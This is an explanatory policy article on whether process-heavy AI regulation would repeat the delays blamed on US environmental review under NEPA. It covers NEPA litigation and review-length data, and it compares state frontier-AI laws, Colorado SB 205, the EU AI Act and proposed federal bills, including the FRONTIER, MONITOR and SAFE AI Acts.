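# Would process-heavy AI regulation repeat the delays of environmental review?

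## What is environmental review, and why do critics say it blocks building?

The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) requires US federal agencies to study the environmental effects of major actions before taking them. Congress passed it in 1969 and President Nixon signed it on 1 January 1970. It applies to projects that agencies build, fund or permit, so it covers a private solar farm on federal land and a state highway built with federal money. NEPA allows an agency to go ahead with a project that will damage the environment, as long as the agency has studied the damage properly.

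Critics blame the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) for much of the slowness and cost of building in the United States. Governments have passed or proposed rules that require AI developers to write an impact assessment (a study of the harms a system might cause), hold a licence, or wait for a regulator's agreement before releasing a model. Opponents of these rules cite NEPA as a warning, and expect that a modest duty to study and disclose will again become a way to delay almost anything. Whether the comparison holds depends on how NEPA works and how much of the delay it causes.

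### How a review works

The responsible agency's core duty is to write a detailed statement of the likely effects of "major federal actions significantly affecting the quality of the human environment" and of the alternatives to them. Bennon and Wilson (2023), in *NEPA Litigation Over Large Energy and Transport Infrastructure Projects*, note that Congress added the statement requirement to the bill late, that hardly anyone discussed what the statement should contain, and that the idea of courts reviewing it never came up in debate.

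An agency starts by deciding how much study an action needs. A categorical exclusion covers types of action that a statute exempts or that the agency has already judged harmless. It requires little paperwork, and about 95% of reviews end there. When the agency is unsure whether the effects will be significant, it writes an environmental assessment, a shorter study that leads either to a "finding of no significant impact" or to a full environmental impact statement. The law requires the full statement when an action may significantly affect the environment. The Council on Environmental Quality, the White House office that oversees NEPA, estimates that fewer than 1% of reviews go that far.

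An agency begins an impact statement by publishing a notice of intent. It then publishes a draft comparing the proposal with its alternatives, takes public comments, and publishes a final version that responds to them. If the comments or new facts show that something is missing, the agency may add a supplement. Finally, it issues a record of decision announcing what it will do.

Citizens and groups who think the study is inadequate can then sue the agency in federal court, and a judge who agrees may send the study back and halt the project until the agency fixes it. The government is the defendant even when a private company is waiting for the permit. NEPA has no provision for any of this. Courts established these rules, above all in the 1971 *Calvert Cliffs* case, in which a federal appeals court in Washington threw out the Atomic Energy Commission's rules for applying NEPA. The judges said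 they would check closely whether agencies had followed the procedure but would leave the final decision to the agency. By March 1973, opponents of federal projects had filed 363 suits under the law, and judges had issued 51 injunctions.

### Procedural duties and vetocracy

Lawyers call an obligation like NEPA's a procedural duty, meaning that an agency must study, document or consult, whatever it then decides. A substantive standard instead requires a particular result, such as keeping emissions below a set level. A factory's operator can check compliance with an emissions cap by measuring the emissions. A study of consequences has no such clear endpoint, because there is always another alternative to compare or indirect effect to trace. NEPA does contain substantive goals, including safe and healthful surroundings for all Americans, but judges treated these as rhetoric and enforced the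 procedural requirements.

The political scientist Francis Fukuyama uses the word vetocracy for a system in which so many parties can block a decision that little gets done. NEPA gives nobody a formal veto, but Legal Planet's *NEPA as a veto point*, a post on an environmental law blog, explains how it can work like one. An opponent can nearly always name something else the agency could have analysed. During a lawsuit, the developer's financing gets more expensive and political support may lapse, so delay can kill a project that would have won in court. An agency that foresees this either pads its study in advance or tries to win over everyone who might plausibly sue, and it can pursue fewer projects when it has more people to satisfy.

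Bennon and Wilson give examples of what that agreement can cost. The planners of Boston's "Big Dig", which put a city motorway underground, signed more than 1,500 mitigation agreements, and these accounted for half of the project's total cost. In Los Angeles, a judge halted the Century Freeway in 1972, after the state had cleared a third of the route. The state settled in 1979 and finished the road in 1993, at about $2.2 billion against an original budget of $500 million. Both cases are extreme, and the Los Angeles plaintiffs also sued under California's environmental law.

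The Legal Planet post acknowledges that a veto point can be useful because it slows any administration that wants to change course sharply, including one that wants to clear-cut old forests. But it does harm when it slows the thinning a forest needs to keep it from burning.

*The Procedure Fetish* (Bagley 2019) extends the complaint to agency procedure in general. Bagley, a law professor at the University of Michigan, defines proceduralism as all the formal legal obstacles an agency must get past to finish something, and he describes how they accumulated. In 1946 Congress passed a short general statute on agency procedure. From the 1960s judges read more and more into it, until agencies had to publish all their evidence and answer every important comment. Congress added disclosure and open-meeting laws. President Reagan gave a White House office the power to hold up major rules, and more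 compulsory analyses followed in the 1990s. Each step looked reasonable alone, but Bagley compares the accumulation to sediment, which can divert or dam a river.

Bagley attributes this to distrust of agencies. Liberals in the 1970s feared that industry would capture them, conservatives feared that they would be too zealous, and both could agree on more procedure and more judges. Lawyers now defend the result by saying that procedure makes agencies legitimate and keeps them accountable. Bagley thinks both claims are overstated. He points out that congressional Republicans who want less regulation try to slow agencies down with bills that add hearings, analyses and court review. If adding procedure weakens agencies, removing some should strengthen them. An essay from the Niskanen Center, a Washington think tank, describes how "abundance" liberals such as Ezra Klein and Jen Pahlka have taken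 up the argument.

Bagley treats the right amount of procedure as a question of balance and does not want to abolish it. He concedes that good evidence on what most procedures do is missing, and his own case rests on history and legal argument rather than measurements of delay. It concerns procedures that bind the government, which he distinguishes from the familiar complaint that government rules stifle business. Most AI rules bind companies, so his argument applies to them only where a regulator must act, such as by approving a model, before a company can proceed.

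### Why the documents grew

In the summer of 1971, state highway departments drafted 423 impact statements. Most were under 15 pages long, and only six were over 85. The Council on Environmental Quality (2020) collected 656 final statements from 2013 to 2018 and found that they averaged 661 pages, with a median of 447. The appendices, which it counted separately, averaged another 1,042 pages. Since 1978, official guidance had recommended a limit of 150 pages, or 300 for unusually complex proposals. Congress wrote page limits into the statute in 2023, but 35% of impact statements for energy projects still ran past 300 pages after that, according to the Clean Air Task Force (2026), an environmental group.

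The way judges review these studies explains much of the growth. They defer to an agency's judgement on the matters it has studied, but much less when a plaintiff shows that it left out an impact or an alternative. An agency is therefore more likely to lose a case for omitting an effect than for misjudging it. Bennon and Wilson describe how opponents search the draft for missing subjects and raise them in their comments, while the agency protects itself by studying everything. People who work on these documents call this "litigation-proofing".

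Two studies suggest that officials consider the risk of a lawsuit as well as the risk to the environment when deciding how much effort to put into a review. In a 2010 survey, Forest Service staff often ranked the likelihood of a lawsuit and the degree of public controversy above the likely environmental impact in deciding whether a project needs a full impact statement. An older study of the Army Corps of Engineers found that the agency put more than twice as much effort into statements for controversial projects as into statements for other projects. Neither study measures how many pages or months the fear of a lawsuit adds.

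### How long reviews take

The official figures come from the Council on Environmental Quality's *Environmental Impact Statement Timelines (2010-2024)* (2025), which covers 1,903 final statements. The median time from the notice of intent to the final statement was 2.2 years for statements issued in 2024, down from 3.6 years in 2019. Agencies finished 118 of the 1,903 within a year and another 424 within two, but 15 took between 13 and 14 years.

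Those are the heaviest reviews. About 99% of all reviews are environmental assessments or categorical exclusions, and the government doesn't comprehensively track how long those take. The Council cites an average of 9.6 months for environmental assessments that the Department of Transportation both started and completed between 2021 and 2023. That average understates how long assessments take, because it leaves out any that started in those years but finished after 2023.

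### How often agencies end up in court

Estimates of how often agencies face a NEPA suit differ by a factor of more than a hundred, mostly because they differ in which decisions they count. In *Measuring the NEPA Litigation Burden*, Ruple and Race (2020) used thirteen years of government data on 1,499 court opinions to conclude that about one in 450 NEPA decisions led to litigation. Critics at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, reply that around 95% of those decisions are categorical exclusions, which agencies complete for things as small as a picnic and almost nobody litigates.

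Bennon and Wilson studied only big projects, 355 in transport and energy for which agencies completed impact statements between 2010 and 2018. They searched legal databases for lawsuits against each project, and in 2022 they checked each project's status. They found suits against 100 of the projects (28%), and 89 of those 100 involved a NEPA claim.

| Type of project | Projects | Share with a lawsuit | Average years in review |
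|---|---|---|---|
| Solar | 22 | 64% | 2.4 |
| Pipeline | 18 | 50–56% | 2.1 |
| Light rail | 16 | 50% | 5.1 |
| Wind | 13 | 38% | 3.6 |
| Transmission line | 42 | 31% | 3.8 |
| New highway | 31 | 26% | 9.6 |
| Highway improvement | 71 | 20% | 7.1 |

(Bennon and Wilson give both figures for pipelines in different places.)

Energy projects get through review fairly quickly but are often challenged in court, while highway projects spend many more years in review and are challenged less often. Bennon and Wilson attribute this to financial pressure. A private developer with capital at risk would rather finish the study and risk a lawsuit, whereas a public agency is under less pressure to stop revising. This explanation fits the pattern, but the data cannot test it, and some categories contain few projects. In their regressions, solar was the only sector with a statistically significant link to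 litigation. Projects challenged in court were also more likely to be canceled, which could mean that lawsuits cause cancellations or that weak projects attract lawsuits.

By autumn 2022, at least four years after the last of these impact statements came out, 47% of the projects were operating and 14% had been canceled. The rest were still being planned or built.

When agencies are sued over their environmental reviews, they usually win. *Understanding NEPA Litigation*, published by the Breakthrough Institute, a research group that favours faster building, covers 387 appeals cases from 2013 to 2022, of which agencies won about 80%. An average of 4.2 years passed between publication of the review and the end of the appeal, a period that includes time before anyone sued. The institute's follow-up, *The Procedural Hangover*, covers more than 1,400 cases from trial and appeals courts and gives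 a median of one year and seven months in court. About 7% of projects spent more than six years in court. In 26% of rulings, the judge found a legal flaw and ordered the agency to fix it. Agencies again won most appeals in 2025, with 22 outright wins and 3 outright losses in 32 decisions, according to *Recent NEPA Case Law (2025)* by Danko, Hernandez and Wagner.

Breakthrough's leading example is the Smokey Project, a Forest Service plan to thin and burn off fuel on about 7,000 acres of California forest. The Forest Service finished its review in 2012 with an environmental assessment rather than a full impact statement. An environmental group sued in September 2013 over the northern spotted owl. In 2017 a judge ruled that the agency had not looked hard enough at the owl's habitat or at alternatives, and stopped the work. The court lifted that order in 2018 after the agency supplied more analysis,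 and an appeals court ruled for the agency in June 2019. In 2020 the largest fire in California's history burned over the whole site before the work had begun in earnest. Breakthrough concedes that nobody can tell how much the thinning would have helped. The case is also an odd example of meritless litigation, since the first judge found a gap in the agency's study.

Breakthrough concludes from agencies' high win rate that NEPA suits work mainly as a form of delay. Eric Biber, a specialist in public lands law, disputes this in Legal Planet's *Another Attempt to Measure NEPA’s Impact* (2025). The first Breakthrough study counted only appeals, the second stage of a lawsuit, as Legal Planet's *Collecting useful data on NEPA* pointed out. The second study adds trial courts but still misses cases without a decision in the Westlaw legal database. If those cases tended to settle quickly, the study's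 estimate of how long suits last is too high. Neither study counts the projects that nobody sued over. A low success rate is also little help in judging whether suits have merit, or in assessing projects that agencies improved because they feared a suit.

Biber's objections are good ones against the claim that most suits are frivolous. They are weaker against the claim that suits delay projects, because a developer has to wait for the case to end whoever wins it. Resources for the Future's *Taking Green Energy Projects to Court* reports that defendants won most of 41 court cases over solar, wind and geothermal projects, but that the suits ended or helped to end three projects and significantly delayed six more.

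### The defenders' reply

David Adelman, a law professor at the University of Texas, has supplied much of the evidence against the critics. He and Robert Glicksman built a database of NEPA cases from 2001 to 2015, which Bennon and Wilson summarise. It shows about 100 new trial-court cases a year, compared with roughly 100,000 federal actions that could have prompted one. Even among actions that needed an impact statement, Adelman and Glicksman estimate that opponents challenged 20% and that 13% went through litigation. Environmental groups brought 70% of the trial-court cases and won more often than other plaintiffs. Adelman and Glicksman think this suggests that the groups sued on the merits, since plaintiffs who sued merely to stall should lose more often.

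Adelman has also found that most energy projects avoid full federal review. NEPA applies only to federal decisions, so a wind farm on private land that takes no federal money and needs no federal permit does not trigger it. The 64% for solar in the table therefore represents about 14 of the 22 projects that needed an impact statement, and does not cover the many that never did. Critics respond that avoidance can itself do harm. Agencies have long tried to shape or divide projects to keep them below the threshold of "significant" impact, and the number of impact statements fell from 1,776 in 1976 to between 120 and 167 a year in the 2010s. Some of that drop must come from projects that nobody pursued, which cannot appear in any dataset of reviews or lawsuits.

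A long review does not by itself show that NEPA caused a delay. The Council on Environmental Quality did not subtract pauses when it measured review times, and a review may sit idle because the applicant has changed the plan, Congress has not acted, or a state or tribe has asked for something. The NEPA process also covers reviews under other statutes, such as the Endangered Species Act and the Clean Water Act, so some of the measured time goes to permits that the project would need anyway. In addition, the projects that get an impact statement are the largest and most disputed ones, which tend to run late all over the world. The Center for Progressive Reform, a research group that supports strong regulation, concludes that environmental review is rarely the primary cause of delay.

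Ruple and Race found that agencies with longer reviews had fewer lawsuits, and they warned that rushing the reviews might lead to more lawsuits and delay projects. Bennon and Wilson found a similar pattern across sectors but interpreted it as litigation-proofing, in which agencies spend years on extra study to protect themselves from lawsuits. The data fit both interpretations. Telling them apart would require comparable projects that were not subject to NEPA, and Bennon and Wilson doubt that anyone will ever be able to total the law's costs and benefits.

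On this evidence, NEPA seldom blocks a project outright and barely affects most federal actions. For a small class of large projects, it adds a real and unpredictable risk of delay. The share of the total delay it accounts for is unknown.

### NEPA in late 2026

The law has changed a lot since the years most of these studies cover. Congress added deadlines along with the page limits in 2023. In 2025 the Council on Environmental Quality replaced its government-wide regulations, some of which dated from the 1970s, with non-binding guidance. The same year, the Supreme Court told judges in *Seven County* to defer more to agencies.

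A larger change, the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act, reached President Trump's desk at the start of December 2026. Two Republican and two Democratic senators had introduced the bill on 30 September (Jones 2026, *Senate Permitting Reform Bill Clears Hurdle*). The Senate passed it in November by 62 votes to 33. According to *Senate passes Trump-backed permitting bill* (Geman 2026), it would limit the duration of lawsuits and the scope and length of NEPA reviews, and would make it harder for the government to revoke permits. The House passed it on 1 December by 249 to 176, with 46 Democrats in favour (Williams 2026, *House Passes Permitting Bill With Support From 46 Democrats*).

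*Permitting Bill Clears Congress Amid Deep Divisions* (Gearino and Lavelle, 2026) reports that advocates of clean energy and of fossil fuels were on the same side of the bill, while many environmental groups warned of disaster. Hakeem Jeffries, the Democratic leader in the House, objected that the bill cuts the time people have to sue from five years to 150 days, according to Inquisitr's *House votes 213-210 to advance Trump-backed energy permitting bill* (2026). The Breakthrough Institute puts the existing limit at six years. The cut may matter less than either number implies, because in Breakthrough Institute data the typical project was first challenged within six months of approval. The White House celebrated the bill in *Most Significant Bipartisan Victory in Decades* (2026). The votes show how widely the critics' account has spread among legislators, but they add no evidence about what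 causes the delay.

### Five features to look for

When critics of AI regulation cite NEPA, they mean the law as it worked from the early 1970s until these reforms. Their case against it rests on five features that reinforce one another. For instance, an open-ended study would matter much less if nobody could sue over what it left out. The research supports the claim that these features cause delay better than it supports any estimate of how much. An AI law or bill can be tested by checking it for the same five features.

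1. The trigger is broad. Almost any federal project, grant or permit sets off some level of review, and the threshold for a full one is the vague word "significant", over which agencies and their opponents have fought in court for decades.
2. There is no substantive stopping point. NEPA fixes no level of harm at which a project passes or fails, so no finding can bring the study to an end.
3. There was no firm deadline. For more than fifty years the statute put no limit on how long a review could take, and an applicant whose review was unfinished simply went without the permit.
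4. Outsiders can sue. Neighbours and national campaign groups can take the agency to court, and opponents who want a project dead may get what they want from the delay even if they lose the case.
5. The agency pays for omissions and not for slowness. A judge could throw out a study because of a subject it failed to cover, while a study that arrived three years late carried no comparable penalty.

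## What steps do AI laws and bills require before a model is used or released?

California, New York and Illinois have laws on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models. These laws require developers to publish safety plans and report incidents, but let them release a model without asking permission. Europe's rules are more demanding, as are three bills before the US Congress. Two of those bills would hold back some models until the government tests or approves them.

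Most of these laws define a frontier model by the amount of computation used to train it. The three states set the threshold at 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, and the European Union presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" above 10²⁵. A developer can calculate before training whether a model will exceed these thresholds, whereas it is hard to predict whether a project's effects will count as "significant" under NEPA. Other rules, including Colorado's and many of the EU's, depend on what a system does, such as screening job applicants, and apply to systems of any size.

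### Safety plans and incident reports: California, New York and Illinois

By October 2026, California had enacted SB 53, New York the RAISE Act and Illinois SB 315, according to *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) from AEI, a conservative think tank. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compares state and federal proposals and shows that the three laws share most of their structure.

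The largest developers must publish a safety framework, which explains how they test for catastrophic risks, what level of risk they treat as too high, and how they protect the model from theft. California requires this of companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Anyone who releases a new frontier model, or a substantially modified version of an old one, must also publish a report on its uses, limits and risk assessments. The report is due no later than the release.

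Developers must then report serious safety incidents to the state within 15 days in California, or 24 hours when someone is in imminent danger, and within 72 hours in New York and Illinois. Penalties can be up to $1 million per violation in California and up to $3 million for repeat violations in New York and Illinois. Illinois also requires independent third-party audits of large developers.

None of the three states sets a level of risk that a model must stay below. The developer chooses its own thresholds and decides whether the model has met them. California can fine a large developer that breaks its own published framework. But no official has to read the documents before release, so a regulator's backlog can't delay a model's release. In California and New York, only the state can sue over a breach of these duties.

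AEI, a think tank that usually favours light regulation, calls mandatory transparency the right starting point because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can.

### Impact assessments: Colorado

Colorado's SB 205, which the legislature passed in 2024, comes closest to NEPA in form. It requires an impact assessment for AI systems that make, or are a substantial factor in making, "consequential decisions" in eight areas: education, jobs, lending, government services, health care, housing, insurance and legal services.

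The company using the system writes the assessment, which must describe the system's purpose, the data it processes, the known or foreseeable risks of discrimination and the steps taken against them. The company must repeat the assessment every year and within 90 days of a substantial modification. Many businesses with fewer than 50 employees are exempt. The developer must give its customers the documents they need for their assessments.

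SB 205 requires companies to use "reasonable care" to protect people from algorithmic discrimination. If a company has completed the required steps, courts presume it used reasonable care unless the evidence shows otherwise. No official approves the assessment, but the attorney general can demand a copy. Only the attorney general can enforce the law, since private parties cannot sue under it.

Colorado's law was due to take effect in February 2026. In 2025 legislators moved the date to 30 June 2026 to give themselves another session to rewrite it. The 2024 text is therefore a better guide to how an impact-assessment law can work than to what Colorado companies must do today.

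### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act contains two separate sets of duties, one for risky uses of AI and one for general-purpose models.

A system is "high-risk" if it is intended for a use on the Act's list, such as hiring or credit scoring, or serves as a safety component in a regulated product, such as a medical device. Before selling it, the provider must set up risk management, check the quality of its data, write technical documentation, keep logs and design the system so that people can oversee it. The system must also reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. It then goes through a conformity assessment, a formal check that it meets these requirements. For most uses on the list, the provider does this check itself. Many regulated products need an outside certifier, and a certifier with a backlog could delay a sale.

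Public bodies, banks and some insurers must also study the effects on people's fundamental rights before they first use certain high-risk systems. This study is the Act's closest equivalent to an environmental impact statement. They must send the results to a national authority but don't need its consent.

The high-risk duties were due to begin in August 2026 for the listed uses and in August 2027 for AI in regulated products. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, moved those dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, National Law Review, 2026). The European Commission had proposed the postponement partly because the technical standards companies need were running late.

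The EU added rules for general-purpose models to the AI Act during negotiations, after ChatGPT appeared, according to *Toward a Federal Framework* from CSIS, another Washington think tank. Providers must document their models and publish a summary of the training data. If a model is above the systemic-risk threshold, its provider must also test it, reduce the risks found and report serious incidents. No one has to approve a model before release, but since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict their sale and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as The Next Web reported that month. People can complain to the authorities about a high-risk system, but the Act itself gives them no right to sue a provider for an inadequate study.

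### Licensed private auditors: the FRONTIER Act

All three federal bills are at an early stage. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill that has not passed by then must be reintroduced.

Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act in July 2026 with two more sponsors from each party. It went to committee on 23 July, according to LegiScan's bill-tracking page, *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Trahan has since revised the bill without Obernolte. The details below come from the July text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026).

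The July bill uses the states' computation threshold and sorts developers into three tiers, each of which adds duties to the one below.

- **Frontier developers**, meaning anyone who trains a frontier model, publish a report on each new model no later than its release, and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours.
- **Large frontier developers** have had revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI over the past three years. They also publish a safety framework, follow it, and hire an outside auditor each year to check that they have done so. They must file ownership and contact details with the Commerce Department before developing or operating a frontier model.
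- **Very large frontier developers** have had revenue above $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on AI over the same period. They must also hire an independent verification organization.

An independent verification organization is a government-licensed private body that audits AI developers. It assesses whether a company's safety plan is good enough, while an ordinary compliance auditor checks whether the company has followed it. To get a licence, the organization must show that it is independent of the AI industry and submit its testing methods to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who decides whether they are adequate.

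At least every six months, the verifier must send a report to the developer and the Under Secretary at the same time. The developer has 14 days to describe how it will fix any problems, and the verifier then has seven days to say whether it considers those fixes adequate. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must send its formal response to the Under Secretary and publish a redacted copy of the report. The developer can keep releasing models throughout this process.

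The bill fines developers for denying access, missing these deadlines or misleading the regulator. It doesn't directly fine them for refusing a recommended fix, but the Under Secretary's rules must cover when corrective action becomes compulsory. A verifier that finds an imminent catastrophic risk has 72 hours to refer the case to the Secretary of Commerce.

The verifier applies a substantive standard to the developer, requiring that the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Catastrophic risk means the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. NEPA has no such test. But two competent verifiers could disagree widely about a model's benefits, or about the probability of a disaster that has never happened, and the standard includes no measurement that would settle the disagreement.

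Supporters of independent verification expect competition to keep it fast. The Foundation for American Innovation, whose staff are among NEPA's critics, argues that developers will avoid verifiers with a reputation for slowness or incompetence. It traces the idea to a 2023 proposal for "regulatory markets" by the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic's Jack Clark, in which government would set the goals and licensed private regulators would compete over how to meet them. Fathom, a group that promotes independent verification, adds that verifiers could update their methods without waiting for Congress to change the law.

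Developers choose their own verifier, so they might avoid strict ones as well as slow ones. The bill's main protection against this is that the Under Secretary must revoke a verifier's licence if models it approved turn out to be inadequately protected, unless the verifier had identified the problem and the developer failed to fix it. Lawsuits would add little pressure, because the bill makes verifiers immune from almost all claims over a catastrophe except those for willful misconduct that kills or seriously injures someone.

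A shortage of verifiers would at first delay the audits rather than the models, because the duty to hire a verifier begins a year after the Under Secretary licenses the first one able to take a client. After that, the bill makes no exception for a developer that can't find one, so a shortage could become a problem later. The bill requires government auditors to report each year on whether there are enough verifiers.

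The July bill also lets the Secretary of Commerce issue an order to stop a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. The order can cover training and use inside the company as well as release. A provisional order lasts at most 45 days. The developer has 10 days to ask for a hearing. The Secretary then has 30 days to decide and must show that the evidence supports the order. A final order lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it only with a new finding based on current facts.

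Under these limits, if a regulator misses its deadline, its order lapses and the developer may proceed, whereas an applicant with an unfinished NEPA review has no permit. The Secretary could still keep a model off the market indefinitely, but would have to justify the ban every 90 days. One federal court in Washington would hear challenges to final orders and would have to set a timetable within 10 days.

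The July bill would also override state rules on the same subjects. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* names the California, New York and Illinois laws as examples of what this provision targets. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, report that Trahan's revision instead leaves stronger state laws in place, still relies on independent verifiers and sets no binding federal safety standards. They call the revision the least prescriptive of the three bills now under discussion.

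### Approval before release: the MONITOR Act

Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December 2026, according to Targeted News Service. The bill would create a licensing system under which advanced models need approval before release. Independent verification organizations would do the testing. Hashim and colleagues say this would in effect turn the Trump administration's existing reviews of new models into law. OpenAI advocated licences for powerful models in 2023.

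MONITOR is much closer to environmental review than the state laws are, because a developer would have to wait for someone else's decision rather than publish its documents and proceed. How long it waited would depend on the test a model must pass, the time allowed for the decision and the default outcome if that time runs out. Hashim and colleagues' short summary doesn't cover any of these, so we can't tell from it whether the bill would reproduce NEPA's delays.

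### Government evaluators inside companies: the SAFE AI Act

Two Democrats, Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, and a Republican, Celeste Maloy, are drafting the SAFE AI Act in the House. They announced an outline on 19 November in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026). According to Targeted News Service, they released a discussion draft on 2 December, which is a text published for comment before a bill is formally introduced.

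The draft would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before anyone, including the companies' own staff, used them. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the Secretary of Commerce could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Hashim and colleagues consider it the strongest of the three bills.

It would also give new powers to CAISI, the Commerce Department centre that tests AI models. CAISI could make companies set limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow or on the resources used to build them, and could require meaningful human oversight. Hashim and colleagues say this would in effect let CAISI ban fully automated AI research. Developers would be liable for unintended actions that their models take against other people, and states could adopt stronger protections of their own.

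Depending on how it is worded, a binding standard could give the evaluators a clear point at which to stop analyzing, which NEPA never gave agencies. An evaluator can check a model against a fixed score on a fixed test, but a standard of "acceptable" danger could lead to the same repeated requests for more analysis that lengthened impact statements.

Most of the draft's measures would take effect 18 months after it became law, although the Secretary's emergency power to halt a model would begin almost immediately. Hashim and colleagues call the 18-month delay the bill's biggest problem because AI is developing so quickly. This and the postponements in Colorado and the EU suggest that delay can weaken AI rules before it affects any product, whereas NEPA usually delays the project itself.

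### How the rules compare with environmental review

The table compares each rule with the five features blamed for NEPA's delays. The NEPA row describes the law before its recent reforms. President Trump signed the latest of these on 3 December 2026, according to News From The States' *Trump signs measure to speed federal environmental reviews* (2026). "Unclear" marks points that Hashim and colleagues' summary does not settle.

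| Law or bill | What triggers it? | Is there a substantive stopping point? | Must the project or model wait? | Can outsiders sue over the study? | Does slowness hurt whoever controls the timing? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NEPA before the reforms | Almost any federal action; full study if effects may be "significant" | No | Yes, with no firm deadline | Yes | Rarely |
| State frontier laws | 10²⁶ operations; more duties for large companies | No, developers set their own | Only for the developer's own report | No in California and New York | Yes |
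| Colorado SB 205 (2024 text) | Consequential decisions in eight areas | Partly: reasonable care | No official approval | No | Yes |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Listed uses and regulated products | Partly: general requirements | Until the provider's check, or an outside certifier's | No right in the Act | Yes, except where an outside certifier decides |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | General-purpose models; more duties above 10²⁵ operations | Partly: reduce systemic risks | No official approval | No right in the Act | Yes |
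| FRONTIER Act (July text) | 10²⁶ operations; three tiers of developer | Partly: benefits must outweigh risk | Only under an emergency order, which lapses after 45 or 90 days | No | Yes |
| MONITOR Act | Advanced models | Unclear | Yes; time limit unclear | Unclear | Probably not |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Frontier models | Yes: government standards | Yes, for testing; time limit unclear | Unclear; developers are liable for some harm | Probably not |

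The AI laws enacted so far share few of NEPA's features. Their triggers are mostly narrower, the studies they require rarely need approval, and private groups have little power to challenge what a study leaves out. The MONITOR and SAFE bills are more like NEPA, because both would make a release depend on someone outside the company.

A computation threshold still leaves room to argue over which model updates need a new report. Developers update their models constantly, and the state laws and the July FRONTIER Act require a new report after a "substantial modification". The July bill defines this as a "significant change" in how a developer deploys a model, including a new feature, that makes a new risk assessment necessary. That wording is about as vague as NEPA's. The bill gives the Under Secretary 180 days to write clearer criteria, and until then a cautious company might write a new report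 for every update. The burden would be limited, because the developer writes the report itself and can publish it on the day of release.

### Duties on companies and duties on agencies

NEPA places its duties on government agencies, while most AI rules place them on companies. When a judge finds a gap in an environmental study, the judge can also overturn the agency's permit, which stops the project. If a developer's safety framework leaves out a risk, the state may be able to fine the company, but there is no government approval for an opponent to overturn.

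Companies also have more reason than agencies to work quickly, because a late report holds up their own product. Bennon and Wilson attribute the faster reviews of private energy projects to the same pressure. When a company writes its own assessment, an inadequate study may be a greater risk than a delay.

The difference narrows when a regulator has to act first, because each hearing, analysis or consultation Congress requires of it can also delay the company. Even the July FRONTIER Act requires the Under Secretary to write several sets of rules and take public comment on each, and companies or campaigners might challenge those rules in court. If a judge struck down the rules for licensing verifiers, the audits could stop, but developers could keep releasing models. Losing the rules for approving models under MONITOR might leave developers with no lawful way to release one, unless the act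 allowed releases to continue in the meantime.

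## Would AI impact assessments turn into defensive paperwork?

NEPA's impact statements grew from a few pages to several hundred, partly because agencies wanted to protect themselves in court. AI impact assessments descend from those statements. Colorado's law and the EU AI Act require them for some uses of AI, but no official has to approve them, so a company's main burden would be writing them. Critics expect companies to write long, defensive documents or to avoid AI to escape the paperwork. Experience with similar requirements already in force suggests that weak compliance is more common. In New York City, few employers publish the audits that a 2021 law calls for, and the city has barely checked them.

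### Where the idea came from

Since 1970, governments and companies have adapted NEPA's impact statement to many other subjects, including privacy, policing, criminal sentencing and human rights. *An Institutional View of Algorithmic Impact Assessments* (2021), by UCLA law professor Andrew Selbst, traces how the idea reached AI. In 2016 a group of researchers proposed a "social impact statement" for algorithms, with questions for developers to answer during design, before launch and after launch. Other proposals were based directly on NEPA, including one by Selbst and one published in 2018 by the AI Now Institute, a research group. The European Parliament's research service built on AI Now's version in 2019.

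The proposals based on NEPA kept its round of public comments and its open-ended questions, which ask the author to explore every reasonable alternative. Selbst notes that such an assessment could run to hundreds of pages. These proposals dealt mainly with government agencies, but in 2019 members of Congress introduced the Algorithmic Accountability Act, which would have required assessments from companies with many users.

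Supporters hoped an assessment would make developers think about harm while the design was still easy to change. They also wanted a record of what developers chose and why, so that investigators and lawmakers could learn from it when something went wrong. Selbst thinks assessments are most useful when a project's effects are hard to predict, the people building it have little reason to study them, and the public has no other way to find out.

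He gives a medical example. Suppose doctors miss 20% of cases of a cancer that a careful doctor would always catch, and an AI system misses 15%. A hospital could hardly be negligent for using the better tool, so patients whose cancer it missed would have no remedy. If the developer had to document which kinds of patients the system tends to misdiagnose, doctors would know when to doubt it.

Even researchers sympathetic to impact assessments worried that they could become paperwork. In *Governing Algorithmic Systems with Impact Assessments*, Watkins, Moss and colleagues (2021) compared assessments in five fields, including the environment, privacy and human rights. They warned that assessments tend to turn ethical questions into compliance exercises, because an institution can act only on "impacts" it has defined and measured, and these may differ from the harms people suffer. They also noted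 that there was little evidence on whether AI assessments would work.

### Dean Ball's case against assessments

Dean Ball thinks impact assessments are perhaps the worst possible way to regulate AI. He compared them to environmental review in *On Algorithmic Impact Assessments*, published in June 2024 in his AI policy newsletter, Hyperdimensional. He argues that the word "impact" suggests a blow, so an impact assessment presumes that its subject will do damage. In his view, environmental review treats large construction projects as guilty until their builders prove otherwise, and AI assessments would do the same to software.

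This argument is weak if it rests on the word alone, since most NEPA reviews end in a categorical exclusion with hardly any study. Ball's point about comparison is better. A bank's loan officers may be biased too, and a study that examines only the software can't show whether replacing them with it would make lending fairer. Legislators could meet that objection by requiring companies to compare the system with the process it replaces, much as NEPA statements compare a project with its alternatives.

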